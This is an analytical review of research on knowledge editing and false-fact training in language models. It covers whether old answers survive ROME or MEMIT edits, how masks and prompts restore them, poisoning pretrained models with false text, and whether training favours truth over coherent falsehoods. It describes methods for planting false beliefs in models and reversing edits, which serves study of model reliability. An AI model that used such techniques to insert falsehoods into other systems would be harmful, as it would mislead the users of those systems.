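When an edit is lost, the model doesn't always return to its old answer. One edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning, the model answered London.

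### Training on the opposite claim

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) deliberately trained models against facts they had already learned, whereas unrelated training erodes a fact only by accident. They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on text about 52 well-known facts, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. For example, the correct answer for what hockey players hit was "puck" and the wrong one was "ball". The text imitated social media posts, encyclopedia entries, news reports, forum threads and academic papers, and they varied the share of it with wrong answers from 10% to 100%.

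The first version of the paper, from October 2025, and the revision of February 2026 differ a good deal on how often the models switched to the wrong answer:

| Share of false text | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21–28% | 5–9% |
| 50% | Over 60% for most models | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | 79–91% | Over 55% |

The revised figures are safer to rely on. The revision's abstract gives over 55% for shares of 50% to 100%, but the results reach that level only for shares of 90% or more. Larger models did not resist consistently better in either version.

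If the clean text gave the correct answers to the same questions, as the paired design suggests, then at a share of 50% the models saw the correct and wrong answers about equally often. Yet they gave the wrong answer only about 30% of the time. They may have favoured the correct answers because they already gave them when the training began, rather than because those answers were true. A well-established misconception might have been just as hard to replace.

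Churina and colleagues found that models readily changed their answers on the fastest animal and the golfing term for one under par, but kept their answer on the year of a global influenza epidemic. They conclude that common, concrete facts are the most vulnerable and specialised ones the most stable. But their stable facts also include the word for a doctor who cuts the body, and "surgeon" is hardly specialised. With 52 facts, the wording of the questions and the choice of wrong answers could easily produce such a pattern.

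Churina and colleagues also looked for traces of the correct answer inside the retrained models, using the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into scores for possible next words. For the fastest animal, a 3-billion-weight model scored "cheetah" above "tiger" through roughly the first 27 of its 36 layers, then sharply reversed. Averaged over all 52 facts, the change was also concentrated in the last layers. After training on false text alone, the correct answer scored 7.3 lower than the false one at the final layer, but only about 0.5 lower in the middle layers.

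The model may therefore retrieve the truth and then override it. But the middle layers showed almost no average preference even early in training, so we can't say that most of them hold the truth. A score near zero could also mean the lens doesn't work well in those layers.

In the revision, they tried to recover the correct answers by patching, which replaces some of a model's activations during a run, and restored up to 56.8% of those answers. Patching normally copies activations from a version of the model that still answers correctly. If they did that here, the correct answers may have come from the copied activations rather than from anything left in the retrained model. The result does show that the rest of the retrained model could still turn the right activations into the right answer.

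The revision includes a control that most studies of side effects lack, a 3-billion-weight model trained on the same schedule with no false text. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, eventually fell 0.15 to 0.17 from a starting level of 0.529. Models of the same size trained with false text averaged 0.12 to 0.16 below that level. The clean model declined more slowly but ended up about as low, so most of the loss seems to come from the extra training itself, although Churina and colleagues attribute the damage to the false text.

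These experiments only replaced truths with errors. A fair test would also start with errors as firmly established in the models as those truths, and measure how much true text it takes to replace them. *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, a student project by Le-Cascarino, comes closer because it inserts claims with SDF and then tries to reverse them. It uses only 34 questions, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, and only a very large difference between insertion and reversal would be more than suggestive.

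### The old answer beneath the edit

An edit that passes every standard test can still leave the old fact in the model. The clearest evidence comes from *One Mask to Rule Them All*, which reverses edits by setting a small part of the edited weights to zero. In its example, an edit changes what Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. The experimenters made thousands of separate CounterFact edits with ROME and MEMIT, then trained a single mask, a grid of ones and zeros that selects which entries of an edited weight matrix to set to zero.

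The experimenters trained the mask to make the old answer more probable than the new one while deleting few weights and keeping the model's predictions close to the original model's. They trained it on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 edits to other facts. The edited models almost never preferred the old answer before masking, but with the mask they preferred it for 68% to 82% of the test edits, depending on the model and method. The masks deleted between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the layer.

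For GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, the figure was 82%. This is about as full a recovery as possible, since the unedited model preferred the true answer in only about 78% of CounterFact cases. The mask wasn't trained on the test facts, so it couldn't have stored their individual answers. It may have learned to favour common answers to some extent, because the 1,700 facts cover only ten relations and share 204 original answers.

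According to the study, ROME and MEMIT drown out the old fact instead of erasing it. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer promotes the new answer about 35 times as strongly as it normally promotes an original one, and attention in later layers then concentrates on this signal. When the experimenters made new ROME edits with the mask in place to remove the excess attention, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so the edits seem to depend on that attention.

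It isn't surprising that the old fact survives an edit to a single layer, because the other layers still contribute to "radium" as they did before. A wrong old answer would survive for the same reason.

Other experimenters have brought old facts back without touching the weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes first. They tried three kinds of text: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question that mentions it. These are the rates at which Llama 3 8B returned to the old answer on facts from CounterFact, in percent:

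| Editing method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

All four methods had scored 100% on the plain prompts. But the rates don't show how often edits in general are superficial, because Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND returned to the old answer. They didn't use AlphaEdit to select cases, yet it had the highest rates for two of the three kinds of text, so the weakness carries over between methods.

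Copying is a further problem, because all three kinds of text contain or describe the old answer. If "Paris" appears ten times in the prompt, the model may copy it whether or not the old fact survives. Putting a third city in the prompt instead would give a baseline for copying.

Xie and colleagues traced the relapses to certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) near the end of the model. In Llama 3 8B edited with MEMIT, they could decode the old answer from part of one head's weights in about 52% of cases, and the new answer in about 7%. This is better evidence that the old fact remains than the relapses are, but a head that specialises in copying names might give a similar result.

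### Old errors beneath corrections

The old answer in these experiments was nearly always true. *One Mask to Rule Them All* uses only CounterFact, and Xie and colleagues kept only facts that the unedited model answered correctly. The evidence that truth is more stable therefore comes only from truths surviving after someone edits in a falsehood. None of the studies systematically tests whether an old false belief survives a correction.

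Xie and colleagues illustrate superficial editing with an edit that changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, which was a true update when their paper came out in May 2025. The edited model named Trump, but it went back to Biden after the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" This single case suggests that an outdated answer can survive a true edit, though the old answer had been correct when the model learned it.

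In one example from Cheng and colleagues, the unedited model wrongly placed Ramalinaceae, a family of lichen-forming fungi, in Lamiales, an order of flowering plants. An edit corrected this to Lecanorales, but later fine-tuning erased the correction. The model then answered "Ramalinaceae", repeating the name from the question instead of returning to its old mistake. In another example, an edit changed the origin of an Indian television programme to Poland, and after fine-tuning the model returned to the true answer, India. This pair is weak evidence that truths come back and errors don't, because the model had probably learned the programme's origin much more firmly than the classification of lichens, and in the case of the Paris engraver, the true workplace didn't come back.

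In HalluEditBench, some corrections to Llama 2 7B failed under objections. These failures don't show whether the old fact survived, because a model that abandons the correct answer could return to the old error, make a new one or give no answer.

Experimenters could test this directly with the mask. They could collect questions that a model consistently gets wrong, correct the answers with ROME, and train a mask on some of these edits to restore the old answers. They could then count how often it restores the old errors on the rest. For comparison, they would need to repeat this with false edits to facts that the model held with the same confidence. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 both to Frankfurt as Germany's capital and to Canberra as Australia's, they could change the first to Berlin and the second to Sydney, then apply the mask trained on each kind of edit.

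Nothing in ROME's algebra would make Canberra come back more often than Frankfurt, but the neighbouring facts could if the model uses them. They would still support Canberra after the edit, whereas they never supported Frankfurt.

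## Whether training itself favours truth when right and wrong answers compete

A pretrained model's training text usually gives Canberra as Australia's capital far more often than Sydney. If an edit that changes the answer to Sydney doesn't last, the cause could be that Canberra is true, that it is more familiar, or that related facts support it. These causes are easier to separate in models trained from scratch, which start with no prior beliefs. An experimenter who writes all the training text decides how often each answer appears and whether the wrong answers follow a rule. If a model still favoured right answers after seeing right and wrong ones equally often, the cause would have to lie in the training process.

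### The cost of scattered errors

Compression is the main candidate explanation for why training might favour truth. A language model learns to assign higher probability to its training text. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for something with probability p, so raising the text's probability is equivalent to storing it in less space. *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* (Krestnikov, 2026; also known as *Truth as a Compression Artifact*) proposes that models prefer true answers only when the false ones are harder to compress.

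Suppose a training text contains 1,000 right answers to arithmetic problems and 1,000 wrong ones. The right answers all follow from the rules of arithmetic, which a model has to learn only once. If each wrong answer is one of ten equally likely slips, recording which slip occurred takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, each time, and 3,300 bits in total. But if the wrong answers form a coherent falsehood, meaning that they all follow one false rule, the model has to learn that rule only once too. The total length of the description is

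$$L = L(T_1)+L(T_2)+L(z_1,\dots,z_n)+\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(a_i\mid T_{z_i})$$

where T₁ is the correct system, T₂ is the source of the errors, and zᵢ records which of the two produced the answer aᵢ. Random errors make the last term large, and a coherent falsehood doesn't.

This argument is informal and incomplete. If half the text gives the right answer, the best possible predictor assigns that answer a probability of 50%, no matter how many forms the errors take. Raising it to 59% would make the predictions worse by about 0.02 bits per answer. So if training favours truth, the reason must be how real networks learn, not what would compress the text best.

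### One right answer against many wrong ones

To test the hypothesis, Krestnikov trained small transformers on worked solutions to four kinds of mathematics problem. In the main set, each of 5,000 problems appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. For example, the right answer to 3(2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15. In the random condition, the wrong solution has an arbitrary but plausible error in one step, which might give 2x + 11. In the coherent condition, the wrong solution to every problem of this type multiplies only the first term in the bracket, so the wrong answer to this one is always 2x + 5.

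A pairwise test checks whether a model gives the right answer to a problem a higher probability than a wrong one, which favours the right answer when errors take many forms. The first version of the paper used this test and reported that, with random errors, the right answer was more probable in 83.1% of pairs. A model with no preference between right and wrong that had learned ten possible errors would give the right answer 50% and each error 5%. The right answer would then beat any single error every time, with 50/55, or 91%, of the pair's combined probability. A coherent false rule produces only one wrong answer, which would also get 50%, so the same lack of preference would produce a tie.

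The revised paper therefore compares the right answer c with every error e that the generator could have produced:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(c)}{P(c)+\sum_{j=1}^{N}P(e_j)}$$

In the example this is 50/(50 + 50), so in both conditions 50% means no preference. The table gives the share in percent for models of four sizes. The last two columns come from a second set, in which each problem appears with only one answer, right or wrong.

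| Weights | Random errors, main set | Random errors, second set | Coherent errors, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 50.2 | 47.3 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 57.6 | 49.2 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 59.4 | 50.1 |

At 86 million weights, the preference for right answers over random errors is modest in both sets. In the main set, the share is 59.0%, but it would have been 77.6% if each right answer had been compared with a single error.

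A model can give the right answer a low probability because it can't do the mathematics, so the smaller models' low scores don't mean that they preferred errors. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no errors, the share should have been 100%, but it was 64.1% at 3.5 million weights and 99.7% at 86 million. The smaller models could therefore have a small preference for truth that their scores don't show, while a share clearly above 50% is hard to explain without such a preference.

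Against coherent errors in the main set, the share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. It was more likely below 50% because of answer length than because of a preference for falsehood, since the false rules gave answers that were 0.58 characters shorter on average. An imperfect model loses a little probability to stray characters at every step, so longer answers lose more. On problems where both answers had the same length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

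Frequency easily outweighs any advantage of truth. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest models preferred it in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. Random errors did less damage. With four random errors for every right answer, the largest model gave the right answer a 36.1% share, well above the 20% its frequency would predict but still less than half.

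Scattered errors can also harm a model's output less than coherent ones, even if the model has no preference for truth. A model that always writes its most probable answer will often be right when the errors split their probability among many different wrong answers. Models with 86 million weights solved 52.8% of new problems when trained with random errors, but 35.5% when trained with coherent ones.

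### When the model can predict the error

Random errors differ from a coherent rule in two ways: they take many forms, and nothing in the problem indicates which form will appear. Krestnikov separated these in a later experiment on larger models. Each false answer was the correct product plus a number from a fixed table of ten, and a digit in the problem determined which number to add. If the table assigned 4 to the digit 3, for instance, 7 × 13 would become 95 instead of 91. In other versions, the choice depended on two digits, three digits or all the numbers in the problem, which made it harder to learn. The right answer's share, in percent, was as follows:

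| How the error was chosen | 474 million weights | 3.08 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| From all the numbers (never learned) | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| From three digits | 48.8 | – |
| From two digits | 49.2 | – |
| From one digit | 43.4 | 43.7 |
| One false rule throughout | 49.9 | 49.3 |

The share fell from about 55% to about 43% as the error became easier to predict. The errors chosen from all the numbers follow an exact rule, but no model learned it, and the result was the same as for random errors. A pattern in the errors therefore matters only if the model can learn it.

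It's much less clear that models came to prefer the false answers in the one-digit version. The right answer still held about 65% of the probability when compared only with the error that the table selected. At 474 million weights, this means roughly 43% for the right answer, 24% for the selected error, and a third for errors that the table hadn't selected. A model that had fully learned the pattern would give those other errors no probability, so the right answer's low share looks more like confusion than a preference for the false answers. A perfectly predictable false rule left the right answer's share at 50%, so predictability alone can't explain 43%. Krestnikov also notes that the random and one-digit versions used different problems, so models may have learned the mathematics better from one set.

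### Two failed tests of the compression explanation

If compression explains the preference for right answers, false systems that take more space to describe should lose more probability. Krestnikov tested this prediction in two ways, and it failed both times.

The first test mixed several false rules and assigned them to problems at random. With more rules, a model needs more bits to record which one applies, so training should favour the right answer more. However, the right answer's share of the total probability fell from 47.9% with one rule to 38.7% with ten. Its score in pairwise comparisons rose from 46.6% to 88.3%, but this was because the false probability was split among more answers. The test used only the smallest models, where the share measure is least reliable, so it could have missed a small effect.

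The second test used a single false rule that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. In models with 86 million weights, the right answer's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. The compression hypothesis predicts that this share rises with the number of constants, but it did not. However, the models learned the longer tables of constants less well, so predictability changed along with length.

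The rule with one constant is also an exception to the main finding. It was simple, coherent and false, yet the right answer kept more than half the probability at every model size, from 62.6% in the smallest models to 55.6% in the largest. Training can therefore disfavour a coherent falsehood, though Krestnikov doesn't know which property of this rule was responsible.

A side experiment suggests that the word "coherent" is also misleading here. In one condition, addition always came out one too high and subtraction two too low, so the two operations no longer undid each other. The smallest models still preferred the right answer in only 49.0% of pairs. Each rule was predictable on its own, and the models had no apparent difficulty with the contradiction between them.

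Contradictions may matter more when they appear in the training text. When Krestnikov added steps that checked an answer against another kind of problem, the smallest models preferred the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to testing the argument that neighbouring facts support the truth. But the paper gives only pairwise scores for this condition, and such scores exaggerated the preference for right answers elsewhere.

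Krestnikov withdrew three claims from the first version: that the preference grows with the length of the false description, that coherent errors fall below chance, and that the effect appears at every size. The main contrast also appeared on a second set of problems and in a different model architecture, but one researcher did all of these runs, using one family of mathematical texts. Nobody seems to have replicated them independently yet.

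### False names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov also repeated the comparison on ordinary text, replacing names, dates and places in Wikipedia paragraphs. When each name always had the same replacement, models preferred the original paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. Consistent falsehood did about as well as truth here too, although Krestnikov couldn't control for paragraph length.

With random replacements, models preferred the original in about 70% of pairs, but we can learn very little from that figure. A typical paragraph had eight replaced items, and that exact combination is almost impossible to guess, so even a model with no preference for truth would favour the original nearly every time.

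Paragraphs with a single replaced name didn't solve the problem, because there were about 2,800 possible replacements and even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the original name only 5.6% of the total probability. There is therefore no good measurement of whether training on ordinary prose favours truth over scattered errors.

### Learning which sources to rely on

In Krestnikov's experiments, nothing indicates whether a solution comes from a reliable source. Real text contains many such clues, and a model could use them to favour truth even when false answers are easy to learn.

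Joshi and colleagues' account of truthful personas depends on this, and they tested it on small transformers trained from scratch. The training text consisted of equations, each labelled with the "agent" that wrote it. Every operator had two possible meanings, and the researchers chose one at random to call true. When some agents used the true meanings of all the operators, the model learned to treat them as a group. For another mostly truthful agent, it then predicted the true meaning of an operator that the agent had never used in the training text. When true meanings were scattered among the agents, Joshi and colleagues found no such pattern.

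The model had also computed both answers. From its activations just before it answered, simple classifiers could identify the true answer with at least 91% accuracy and the false one with at least 79%. But the label "true" was arbitrary. The model had learned which agents agree with each other, so the experimenters could have swapped "true" and "false" and found the same thing.

Sources don't need labels for this to work. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that, in a collection of news articles, two events mentioned in the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. They then trained a one-layer transformer on pairs of statements that were either both right or both random. It first memorised the right answers. Later it learned to lower its confidence in the memorised answer for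 the second statement when the first contradicted what it had memorised. "Right" here means the answer that appears most often for a subject, so a popular misconception would count as right.

A model can also carry what it has learned about a source into later training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learns how to learn without a training procedure designed for that purpose. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B in two stages. In the first, they trained it on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each marked with one of two random strings, along with questions and answers about xyz. The answers always fitted the definitions with one marker and never fitted those with the other. The second stage contained only new definitions with the same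 two markers.

Afterwards the model answered questions about the new names better when their definitions carried the reliable marker. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. It also appeared, more weakly, in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles, so the effect doesn't depend on pretraining. For reasons that remain unexplained, when asked directly who a name referred to, the model did better with a third marker it had never seen before than with the reliable one. Training may have reduced the weight the model gives to definitions with the unreliable marker more than it increased the weight given to those with the reliable one.

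*Out-of-Context Abduction* explains the effect by proposing that the model infers which source is reliable because that best explains the answers it has seen. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest a more mechanical cause. After the first stage, a training step on a definition with the reliable marker moved the weights in a direction more similar to the one that would improve the related answers. The same gradient similarity predicted spread in single-fact edits, but here it depended on the source's record as well as on the fact.

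Larger models can do this with sources that are right only some of the time. *Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, on conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots from two invented publications. Examples of some chatbots' behaviour showed which publication was right about them. For chatbots without examples, the model followed the more reliable publication 98% of the time when that publication had always been right, and 92% when it had been right in three cases out of four. When the two were equally reliable, the model chose the first publication 60% of the time.

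Pretrained models already have preferences of this kind. For *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. The model preferred facts written in newspaper style to facts in novel style in 63.9% of comparisons, and correctly spelled text to poorly spelled text in 59.5%. Each fact had only one rival, so splitting didn't distort the scores. The preference for newspaper style disappeared when other text supported both styles equally, and reversed when nine times as much text supported the novels. None of the biographies was true, so the experiment measured a preference for sources that agree with the majority.

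### From small models to edited ones

The result most likely to carry over to editing is that a consistent falsehood can compete equally with the truth when nothing the model has learned contradicts it. Synthetic documents about one false event resemble Krestnikov's coherent rule much more than they resemble random errors. The results from document training fit this. False post-cutoff claims were the ones a truth probe couldn't separate from true ones, and consistent false stories often replaced the old belief during fine-tuning.

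Corrections to published laws are a rare natural example of right and wrong answers competing. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 corrections to European Union law, where the original text contains an error and a later notice fixes it. When the models gave a clear answer, it was the erroneous one 45% of the time. When shown both passages and asked which was correct, they chose the corrected one in 53.4% of cases without labels and 92.9% with labels identifying the correction. Both versions are plausible legal text, so little except the label indicates which one is right. But nobody knows how often each version appeared in the models' training data.

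Source reliability may carry over less well. Slocum and colleagues added famous experts to false documents, but this made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, which fits the preference for formal style, although the rewriting also made the documents more generic. In ordinary pretraining, a model has few chances to compare sources directly. *The SMeL Test* (2025) notes that models often don't see several documents together, let alone several on the same subject. Developers could make sources easier to recognise. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address in front of it and found that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source.

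Krestnikov's models had no prior beliefs, and they divided their probability almost equally between the right answer and a coherent false one. Churina and colleagues also mixed right and wrong answers in set proportions, but the biggest difference is that they started from pretrained models. If such a model resists the wrong answers, the reason could be its earlier training rather than the truth of the right answers.

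Locate-then-edit methods differ even more from Krestnikov's training setup. ROME writes one answer into the weights in a single step, so there is no competition between repeated texts and no pressure to compress them. Krestnikov's experiments also measure which answer a model favours, but not whether that answer spreads, for example whether learning a false rule for multiplication changes the model's answers about areas or prices.

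The problem with pairwise scores does apply to editing. Many studies compare the true answer with a false one to check whether an old true belief has survived. This is fair if the edit inserted that falsehood. But if the training text contained many different falsehoods, the true answer could be more probable than each of them and still have less than half the total probability.

Small models could also supply the matched corrections and corruptions that are hard to find in pretrained ones. An experimenter could train one model only on correct algebra and another only on solutions in which just the first term in a bracket is multiplied, until both are equally accurate under their own rules. Each model would then train on the other's solutions, and the experimenter would count the examples needed to change its answers. If the two counts were equal, the experimenter could add problems that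 check the algebra in another way, such as by substituting a number for x. If the correction then took fewer examples than the corruption, the likely reason would be support from neighbouring facts.
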